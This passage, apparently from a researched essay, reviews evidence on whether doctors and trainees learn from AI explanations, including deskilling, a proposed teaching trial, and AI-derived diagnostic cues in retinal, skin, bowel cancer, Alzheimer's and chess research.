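Contrastive explanations did not help people resist bad advice. When the AI was wrong, people followed it 58% of the time whether they saw the unilateral explanation or the predicted contrast. In those cases, the explanations supported a poor choice, and the total score on the last five questions is not enough to tell whether anyone learned the AI's errors along with its good advice.

Buçinca and colleagues imagine a clinician who favours medication B. The software explains that B has a shorter course of treatment but that medication A is less likely to interact with the patient's other drugs. The researchers suggest that developers could identify the likely alternative (here, B) from clinical guidelines or the clinician's past choices. This sounds like a useful way to teach, but the same method would produce an equally tailored argument if the software recommended the wrong drug.

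Users' own reports are also a poor way to judge such a tool, because how competent people felt was unrelated to how much they learned. Those who chose first and then read why the AI's choice was better felt less competent and less in control than those who saw the contrast before choosing, but the two groups' test scores did not differ significantly.

### When students and residents use AI during a case

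Medical studies in which learners have the AI while they diagnose are easy to confuse with studies in which the AI is part of a lesson and learners take the test without it.

In the randomised trial *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with an LLM diagnosed more accurately than both students without one and the LLM alone. This is evidence of better performance with assistance, but not of learning.

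The same problem affects the evidence on RADHawk, a tool that suggests relevant knowledge to trainee radiologists while they write reports. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, report that trainees who used it finished each case 162 seconds faster and scored 14% higher for accuracy. They point out that the trainees still had the tool when researchers measured their speed and accuracy.

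Misleading AI explanations can make students less accurate while they can see them. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomised 111 novice medical students to answer questions with correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. The correct explanations made no significant difference, and the misleading ones lowered accuracy. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, cite this trial when they describe mis-skilling. But a student who follows a false explanation on one question may not apply it to the next patient, so showing mis-skilling would require testing the students again without the explanations.

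The editorial *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* contrasts Teng's trial with a more encouraging study by Xin and colleagues, who followed 372 senior students through 12 months of clinical rotations. Students who engaged more with AI later reported better AI literacy, which was associated with higher critical thinking scores. The editorial suggests that supervision by senior clinicians may explain why these students benefited. That is possible, but the students rated themselves on questionnaires, so the study can't show whether anyone became better at diagnosis.

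### When AI is part of the lesson

The trial that comes closest to comparing AI with a human teacher involved only 12 radiology residents, four in each group. They were learning BI-RADS, a standard system for classifying breast findings by cancer risk. Li and colleagues report that residents who trained with computer-aided diagnosis averaged 52 out of 100 afterwards, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. They conclude that an AI-based aid "can approach the effectiveness of expert instruction".

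The standard deviations were 7.30, 5.16 and 3.65. With four people per group, the 95% confidence interval for the computer group's 14-point advantage over self-study runs from roughly 3 to 25 points. The computer probably helped, but the benefit could be trivial or very large. Compared with expert teaching, the computer could be anywhere from about 13 points worse to 9 points better. One unusually able resident could also move a group's average by several points. The trial justifies a larger one, but it can't show that the computer is nearly as good as a teacher. Because it compared whole methods of study, it also can't show what explanations contributed.

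Li and colleagues also describe a multicentre randomised trial in which residents learned to diagnose thyroid nodules, which are lumps in a gland in the neck. Over 18 months, AI-assisted training and specialty training both led to higher accuracy than conventional training. This is stronger evidence that AI can help teach, but again the trial did not isolate the effect of explanations.

Fu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-view AI output variability as a teaching resource in a micro-course*, used an AI's inconsistencies to teach residents. Their software assesses one ultrasound image at a time, reporting individual features and an overall risk category, so it may put the same thyroid nodule into different categories depending on the view. An instructor, who never treated the AI's output as the correct answer, showed residents these disagreements and asked them to compare the views, work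 out why the results differed, choose the most representative image and justify a final category.

The researchers randomly assigned 52 residents to this course or to a conventional class with the same instructor, length and teaching cases. They then tested everyone without AI, using 20 new cases in each test.

| Average number correct out of 20 | Before | Right after | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
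| Course using AI disagreements | 11.58 | 14.19 | 12.46 |
| Conventional class | 11.50 | 12.50 | 11.73 |

Right after the course, the residents who took it had a clear advantage of 1.69 cases over those in the conventional class. Four weeks later the difference was 0.73 cases, with a confidence interval from 0.08 in favour of the conventional class to 1.55 in favour of the course. The residents who took the course had kept only about a third of their gain. They still agreed with one another more than the other group did, but this doesn't show that they chose the right categories.

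The course also taught residents a method for comparing views, which the conventional class did not. An instructor might teach that method just as well with two human readings that disagree. Fu and colleagues accept that their results support the course as a whole but do not show that the AI's disagreements had an independent effect.

Mohr, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning*, used counterfactual images instead of words to show what a patient's film might look like with a different condition. In one task, 42 medical students and doctors saw a real film and chose which of two altered versions showed, for example, the same patient without pneumonia. Accuracy rose by 6.8% between the first and second halves of the 18 questions (p = 0.04).

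This improvement may only mean that participants got used to the task. The study had no comparison group and no later test on real films. In another part of the study, participants were less accurate on generated images than on real ones, so students who trained on generated images might also learn features that the generator introduced. Unlike the counterfactuals in the skin cancer audit, these depict a disease rather than explain a classifier's output.

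None of these medical studies gave learners the same AI advice with and without explanations and then tested them without the AI. Their results also differ from those of the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, in which the less experienced doctors kept no clear gain once they stopped seeing the AI's boxes. But those doctors were treating patients, and nobody was using the boxes to teach them.

### What a teacher can do now

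Even so, the experiments give teachers some guidance. A teacher who asks learners to commit to an answer before they see the AI's can see how they reason. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year students in a classroom exercise ranked possible diagnoses before and after they got access to a chatbot. But the second meal experiment suggests that committing first isn't enough. People learned from the explanation when they also found out whether they had been right, so the teacher should return to the case once a biopsy or the patient's recovery has settled the diagnosis.

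A teacher can also withhold the AI's answer and show only a relevant fact or finding. This is easiest with past cases. With a current patient, withholding a diagnosis that the software has already made could delay treatment and would be hard to justify for the sake of a lesson.

Planted errors give learners practice at catching the AI's mistakes. Abdulnour and colleagues cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong LLM answers to clinical scenarios. Li and colleagues recommend a related exercise that uses naturally occurring errors. Residents review cases where the AI disagreed with expert readers and write down why they would accept or override it. Li and colleagues note that no randomised trial has evaluated this approach. Teng's results are a reason to be careful with beginners, who may believe a planted explanation. The teacher should reveal the error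 before the session ends.

Scheduled work without AI preserves practice and lets the teacher see what the learner can do alone. Li and colleagues suggest that residents read some cases both with and without AI under supervision. Occasional days without the software may not be enough to protect skill, since the Polish endoscopists had such days and still found fewer adenomas on them. A teacher would need to check the unaided results and give extra practice to anyone whose performance was declining.

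### How DEFT-AI works

Abdulnour and colleagues propose DEFT-AI, a scheme for supervising learners who use AI. The name stands for "diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and recommendation for AI engagement", according to Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees*. The steps below follow Hill's teaching slides in *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*. In this invented case, a student has asked an LLM about a breathless man and reports that the man probably has a clot in the lung.

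- **Diagnosis.** The supervisor asks what the student herself thinks and what she typed. A handout from an American allergy society, AAAAI (2026), advises asking the learner to "think out loud" at this point. It turns out that she typed "suspected clot".
- **Evidence.** The supervisor asks what supports a clot and what counts against it, and whether she opened the sources the LLM cited. She mentions the man's chest pain, then remembers his fever and cough.
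- **Feedback.** They compare her reasoning with the LLM's and discuss which was better where the two diverged. She had considered pneumonia but dropped it when the LLM sounded certain.
- **Teaching.** The supervisor explains how to weigh the fever against the other findings, and how a suspicion in the question can shape an LLM's answer.
- **AI recommendation.** The supervisor suggests that next time she write down her own list of diagnoses first and leave her suspicion out of the question.

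The scheme asks the student to do the kind of work that Gajos and Mamykina think produces learning. It also deals sensibly with unfaithful explanations, because the discussion is about whether the LLM's claims are true and fit this patient, and the supervisor doesn't need to know what its answer depended on. But the scheme requires a supervisor who has time and knows the medicine well enough to notice an error.

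UCSF's *Diagnosis, Evidence, Feedback and Teaching (DEFT) AI* presents its scheme for supervising students as a way to prevent deskilling. That is a reasonable hope, but it needs to be tested in a trial where students supervised this way later diagnose new patients without AI.

Tsim and colleagues put more of the responsibility on the learner. In their framework, a student decides for each task whether AI should do the work, support her while she does it, or not be used. They warn that a student can choose correctly and still read the AI's help passively, which makes mis-skilling hard to detect. The proposal is theoretical. In one study they cite, 95% to 98% of 157 first-year students working with virtual patients overestimated their own performance. Students who overestimate their skill will often misjudge how much help they need, so a supervisor or an unaided test has to check their judgment.

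### A trial that could show learning from explanations

Suppose researchers randomly assign senior medical students to three groups. Over six weeks, every student reads the same 150 archived chest X-rays. One group works without AI, another sees an AI's diagnosis for each X-ray, and the third sees the same diagnoses with explanations. The researchers fix the diagnoses in advance because asking an LLM for an explanation can change its answer, as happened in Spitzer and colleagues' study.

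The AI's diagnosis is wrong on 30 of the films. On 15 of these, it mistakes a fold of skin for the edge of a collapsed lung, and the explanation points to the line on the film and describes it as the lung's edge. The other 15 errors have no common pattern. Nobody tells the students during the six weeks which diagnoses were right, since that feedback alone could teach them.

Every student is tested without AI on 100 new films before the training, right after it and three months later. Twenty of the films in each test show a skin fold but no collapsed lung. The main comparison is between the two AI groups at three months, and the group trained without AI shows the effect of practice.

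The researchers should report the skin-fold films separately. Imagine these results at three months:

| Films read correctly without AI | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 80 other films | 56 | 60 |
| 20 skin-fold films | 17 | 14 |
| Total | 73 | 74 |

These students learned some medicine from the explanations but also learned the AI's mistake, so the explanations made almost no difference to the totals. To confirm this, the researchers would check that the extra errors on skin-fold films were diagnoses of collapsed lung, and that the students did not overdiagnose it on other films.

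A common formula gives the number of students needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − ρ²) ÷ d²

Here ρ is the correlation between students' scores on the first and last tests. If explanations have as large an effect as Buçinca and colleagues found for contrastive explanations (d = 0.35) and ρ is 0.7, each group needs about 65 students. If half of that effect fades within three months, each group needs about 260 students, or nearly 800 in total, so several medical schools would have to take part.

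A fourth group could see the explanations without the diagnoses, to test whether the result of the third meal experiment holds in medicine. A fifth could see the diagnoses with general textbook passages as long as the explanations. If that group learned just as much, the benefit would come from the extra reading rather than from having the particular film explained.

The volunteers should be students who don't yet report films for patients, because a volunteer who did might act on the planted error before the researchers corrected it. Everyone would need a thorough explanation of skin folds after the last test. If the volunteers were practising doctors, the researchers would have to test for mis-skilling at the end of each session and correct the errors before anyone returned to work. The three-month test could then measure only what the doctors had learned from good advice.

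## Can doctors learn from AI something medicine did not know?

The experiments on meals, exercises and thyroid nodules taught people things that experts already knew. It is harder to learn what a model has found for itself in its training data, because nobody can check the lesson against a textbook. Researchers have to turn the model's success into a claim about patients and then test that claim. The full route has five steps:

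1. A model predicts something from patients' data that experts cannot.
2. An explanation method suggests a cue the model might be using.
3. People state the cue as a hypothesis they can measure, such as "men's retinas have more blood vessels than women's".
4. Researchers test the hypothesis on new patients, without the model.
5. Clinicians learn to recognise the cue and do better unaided.

The models that could tell a patient's race from X-rays, an example from Lim and colleagues, illustrate the first step only.

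The fourth step makes faithfulness less important. Before that test, a doctor has to trust that the explanation correctly shows what the model used. Afterwards, the evidence comes from the patients, so the cue can be real even if the heat map that suggested it was misleading. Faithful explanations still help, because with them researchers test fewer wrong guesses.

### Men's and women's retinas

Ophthalmologists often photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, but they could not tell a patient's sex from the photographs. In 2018 Poplin and colleagues reported that a neural network could. Given a retinal photograph from a man and one from a woman, it would pick out the man's in 97 of 100 pairs, according to Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*. A later network, described in *Predicting sex from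 retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, would do so in 93 of 100 pairs, but its accuracy at classifying single photographs fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on photographs from another clinic.

Poplin's heat maps highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, in 78% of the samples and the blood vessels in 71%. The maps couldn't show how the disc or the vessels differed between men and women.

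To find the difference, Delavari and colleagues trained their own network on a much smaller collection, and it scored between 0.66 and 0.73. They made heat maps with Guided Grad-CAM and used a second method to alter photographs until the network rated them as more male or more female. The "male" versions gained thick, tube-like shapes resembling vessels, and their optic discs became sharper. From these pictures the researchers wrote 14 hypotheses.

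Guided Grad-CAM's pictures are weak evidence of what a network relies on, since Adebayo and colleagues found that the method drew almost the same picture however much of a network they scrambled. Delavari and colleagues used the pictures only as a source of ideas. They measured the 14 features on 100 new photographs, where nine differed as predicted, then measured those nine on 400 more, where five again differed as predicted. The table gives the size of each difference in standard deviations.

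| Difference in men's eyes | First 100 photographs | Next 400 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| More junctions between vessels | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| Greater total length of vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| More vessel coverage in the upper quarter nearest the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Darker ring around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 |

All five differences shrank, most by more than two-thirds. This is expected when researchers pick the largest differences in a small sample, because some of those are large by luck. Without the second test, Delavari and colleagues would have reported four false findings and greatly exaggerated the rest.

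Even the evidence for the five is weaker than it looks. The reported p-values match one-sided tests, which detect a difference only in the predicted direction. Total length and vessel coverage would not have passed the more usual two-sided tests. The 500 photographs also came from only 367 patients, and two eyes from one person are too alike to count as separate evidence.

Next, Delavari and colleagues tried to teach the cues to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Everyone looked at 100 pairs and chose the man's eye in each. They then had about 15 minutes of training, with a short presentation on the differences and 50 practice pairs with feedback. Afterward, they judged another 100 pairs without feedback. The ophthalmologists improved from 51.6% correct to 65.9%, and the others from 52.0% to 66.2%.

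Both groups had started at chance, so they had learned to see something they could not see before. But they took the test straight after the training. The study also had no group that practised with feedback without hearing about the cues, so some of the gain may have come from patterns people noticed for themselves during practice.

Years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with research on telling the sex of day-old chicks, which seemed to need long experience until researchers identified one simple feature. Novices who had the feature explained to them quickly matched the professionals, so a cue like this may be harder to find than to learn.

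Doctors may not need an explanation to find something new. Yamashita and colleagues, encouraged by the networks' success, measured about 40 features that eye doctors already knew how to measure. By combining the features that differed between the sexes, they could classify sex with 77.9% accuracy. Delavari and colleagues object that testing so many features on one set of photographs, without correcting for the number of tests, can produce false findings. Still, knowing that the photographs contained a signal gave people a good reason to look for it.

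This work reached the last step, but only for patients' sex, which is already in every patient's record. Delavari and colleagues chose sex because the label is easy to get, and they acknowledge that their method has not yet proved useful in the clinic. The review *Evolution of Oculomics* likewise describes attempts to predict heart, kidney and brain disease from retinal images as exploratory.

### Sun damage around a growth

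A cue from a skin cancer model had a more obvious medical use. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, trained a network to sort pigmented growths into seven types. They had already found that people often misclassified one type, pigmented actinic keratoses, which long-term sun exposure causes. Grad-CAM maps showed that the network gave more weight to the skin around the growth when it predicted this type than when it predicted the others.

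Tschandl and colleagues had a medical reason to think that colour outside the growth was a real clue to the diagnosis, though it could have been a shortcut like the corner mark on the X-ray. The sunlight that causes actinic keratoses also damages the surrounding skin, whereas other growths often appear on undamaged skin. The researchers suspected that people overlook this damage because they concentrate on the growth.

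To test the idea, researchers gave fourth-year medical students a 30-minute lecture on examining skin growths and asked them to diagnose 25 images. The lecturer then added the tip about sun-damaged skin, and the students repeated the test. Among the 189 students in the analysis, correct diagnoses of actinic keratosis rose from 32.5% to 47.3%, and correct diagnoses overall rose from 55.2% to 59.1%.

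Students' scores on other growths don't seem to have dropped, as they probably would have if the tip had simply made students choose actinic keratosis more often. Six of the 25 images showed actinic keratoses, so a 15-point gain on those images adds about 3.6 points to the total. That is nearly the whole overall improvement, so scores on the other 19 images must have stayed about the same on average.

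The test was otherwise weak. The students saw the same images twice within a short time, and no group repeated the test without the tip. Tschandl and colleagues also did not report covering the background to see whether the network's answer changed, so the network may have used something there other than sun damage.

Doctors already knew that sunlight causes these growths, so the cue was not new to medicine either. The network drew attention to a cue that people could have used but often missed. This is a modest discovery, but it is safe to teach because independent medical knowledge explains why the cue works.

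### Tumour cells next to fat

The strongest medical case is in cancer of the large bowel. After surgery, pathologists examine thin slices of the tumour under a microscope, and doctors use the findings to help decide who needs chemotherapy. *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues, 2021) describes a system, developed using 3,652 cases, that predicts from these slides which patients will die of their cancer. It scored about 0.70 on new patients. Known factors such as the tumour's stage and grade explained only 18% of the variation in its predictions, so it seemed to be using something else.

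To find out what, they used a second network to sort small patches of tissue into 200 groups by appearance. The amount of each group in a patient's slides explained 73% to 80% of the variation in the first system's scores. Pathologists then described the ten most informative groups. The one most strongly linked to a high predicted risk showed small clusters of tumour cells next to a large amount of fat.

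The correlation doesn't prove that the first system relied on this sign, but Wulczyn and colleagues also tested the sign directly against survival. On its own, the computer-measured sign scored 0.66 in one set of patients and 0.68 in another, compared with 0.70 and 0.69 for the full system. People could also identify patches showing the sign, with 87.0% to 95.5% accuracy.

Pathologists then learned to score the sign themselves on an independent set of patients. *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning-Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) reports that the pathologists scored it reproducibly and that their scores separated patients at higher risk from those at lower risk. Google's *Learning from deep learning* (2023) calls this the first demonstration, to the company's knowledge, that medical experts can learn new prognostic features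 from machine learning.

Other pathologists had meanwhile independently described almost the same sign, tumour cells in direct contact with fat cells and no scar-like tissue or inflammation in between. Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024) compared the two signs in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*. Direct contact was visible in 117 of the 175 published patches that showed the computer's sign, including all 25 of the most typical, and in none of 125 patches that did not.

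The human version of the sign may be better. Among 138 cancers without direct contact, about a third still showed the looser machine-learned sign, and those patients did not do significantly worse than the others in that group. The comparison is too small to rule out a real difference, but it suggests that the machine-learned sign predicted survival largely because it often included direct contact.

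Evidence for the human version has since grown. Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026), in *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, pooled results from 5,932 patients in seven groups. Patients whose tumours directly touched fat cells died of their cancer at 1.77 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 1.55 to 2.01), after adjustment for factors that varied between studies but usually included stage. Several of the pooled studies came from the researchers who first described the sign, and all of them examined patients who had already been treated. Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues therefore call for studies that follow new patients over time.

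This sign passed every step, and there is good evidence that it is real. The case is weaker evidence that medicine needs AI to make such discoveries, because people with microscopes found a more precise version of the sign at about the same time. Still, a pathologist who doubts a cue from a neural network has more reason to believe it when colleagues find it without using the network. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* describes another system that produced tissue features that helped predict the cancer's spread to the lymph nodes, and one of these features also showed tumour cells among fat.

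### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

In these cases people found the cue by looking at pictures. Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work, started instead from a network's internal activity. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* examines Pleiades, a model built by the company Prima Mente. Pleiades analyses fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood. Prima Mente used it to build a classifier for Alzheimer's disease from the blood of 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

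Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, a pattern of chemical tags on DNA, and Goodfire expected the model to rely on it. The researchers split the model's activity into features with a sparse autoencoder and calculated which features contributed most to the classification. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine closely tracked the length of the DNA fragments.

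They then replaced the large model with a simple one, a logistic regression that used 11 measurements of fragment length. Several of these counted unusually short fragments, which cancer researchers already study as a sign of disease. The table compares the simple model's results for 25 people from a separate group of patients with those of simple models built from other measurements.

| Measurements used | Score | 95% confidence interval |
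|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Which types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Fragment length did best of the three, but with 25 people the intervals are so wide that its lead could be due to chance. The combined model scored 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease, which suggests it was not detecting brain disease in general.

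Goodfire's only reported independent validation for Alzheimer's is the test on these 25 people, and it says tests in larger groups are under way. It also accepts that fragment length might reflect how the researchers collected the data. For example, white blood cells break down and release their own DNA if a sample stands too long, so fragment lengths could differ if a clinic processed patients' blood more slowly than healthy volunteers' blood. The separate test group makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

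This work has therefore reached the fourth step, in a small first test. If the finding holds up, scientists will have learned something about Alzheimer's, and laboratories might be able to offer a simpler blood test. Doctors would not gain a new skill the way the pathologists did, because nobody can judge the lengths of millions of DNA fragments by eye.

### World champions and AlphaZero

The clearest demonstration that experts can learn new ideas from a machine comes from chess. The program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its neural network for ideas that the best human players lacked.

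They searched the network's internal activity for directions (particular combinations of its numbers) that might represent a concept. Most such directions are useless to a person, so the researchers kept only concepts that were teachable and novel. A concept was teachable if another AI system could learn it, and novel if it contained information missing from human games.

For each remaining concept, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues chose chess positions that illustrated it, together with AlphaZero's moves. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried to solve such positions on their own, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried further positions. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the later version of the study, reports that all four did better after studying AlphaZero's solutions.

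The later version calls the human study preliminary. It had only four players, and some of their improvement could have come from getting used to an unusual kind of puzzle. But they were among the strongest players in the world, so they were unlikely to have been learning chess ideas that were already well known.

The grandmasters learned from worked examples, so nobody had to translate the concepts into words. This avoids a weakness of the sparse autoencoder work on MAIRA-2, where an LLM labelled the features and could describe them only in terms it already had. Concepts without names may be common in strong systems. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers,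 but only 50% to 65% in the deeper ones.

Chess is also a much easier subject than medicine for this kind of learning. Its rules are complete, and AlphaZero wins by following them, so its success is good evidence that its ideas are sound. Chess has no misleading shortcuts like the mark a portable X-ray machine leaves on the sickest patients' films. Researchers can generate as many practice positions as they like and check the answers with a strong program, whereas a pathologist who predicts that a cancer will return may have to wait five years to find out.

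### Three ways a cue can fail

In medicine, the cue may turn out to be a shortcut. The letters on the COVID-19 films would have passed the first three steps, because they predicted the label, heat maps highlighted them, and anyone could have written the hypothesis. Wulczyn and colleagues had a similar problem, as one of their ten most informative tissue groups consisted partly of out-of-focus patches. In the first set of patients, more of this tissue went with a lower predicted risk, so a pathologist could have learned to link blurred slides with a better outlook, even though blur comes from the imaging and not the disease. In a set from later years, the link between this tissue and predicted risk was no longer statistically significant.

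Testing a model on patients from other hospitals and years catches many shortcuts, though DeGrave and colleagues found that some work at more than one hospital. Researchers can also remove likely shortcuts before training. According to the Centre for Brain Health, the team behind the retinal study did this in later work on diabetic eye disease. It matched male and female patients for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease so that the network could not use those differences to tell the sexes apart.

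A cue can also predict an outcome without causing it, and new data won't necessarily reveal this. The link between asthma and survival from pneumonia would have appeared in any hospital that sent patients with both conditions straight to intensive care. It would have passed the fourth step, but using it to decide whom to send home would still have been dangerous.

The same caution applies to tumour cells touching fat. The pooled studies show that patients with this sign do worse, which may be enough to tell a patient what to expect. A doctor might also give these patients chemotherapy because of the sign, but the studies don't show that chemotherapy helps them more than it helps others. Finding out whether it does would take a trial that compares treatments in patients with and without the sign.

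Finally, the signal may be spread over too many weak cues for a person to use. The retinal results allow a rough estimate of how many. Suppose that each cue differs between men and women by a quarter of a standard deviation, about the average of the five that held up, and that the cues are independent and follow a bell curve. Someone who measured k of them exactly and weighed them perfectly would pick the man's eye from a pair with this probability:

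P = Φ(0.25 × √k ÷ √2)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below the value in brackets. One cue gives 57% and five give 65%. Matching the 97% of Poplin's network would take about 113 cues.

The trained ophthalmologists, at 66%, did about as well as five such cues would allow. They had fewer than five separate cues, since junctions, branches and total length all measure much the same thing, which is another reason to suspect that they picked up something extra during practice. The network may have used a few strong cues that nobody has thought of yet. But if the signal is spread over a hundred weak cues, even a faithful explanation could not teach a doctor to match the network by eye.

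The bowel cancer sign was unusual because one visible feature did nearly as well as the whole system. Researchers can't know in advance whether a new signal will be like this, but they could borrow the teachability filter from the chess study. Before asking pathologists to learn a new cue, they could check whether a small, simple model can learn it from a few dozen examples. If it can't, the cue is probably better left to the computer.
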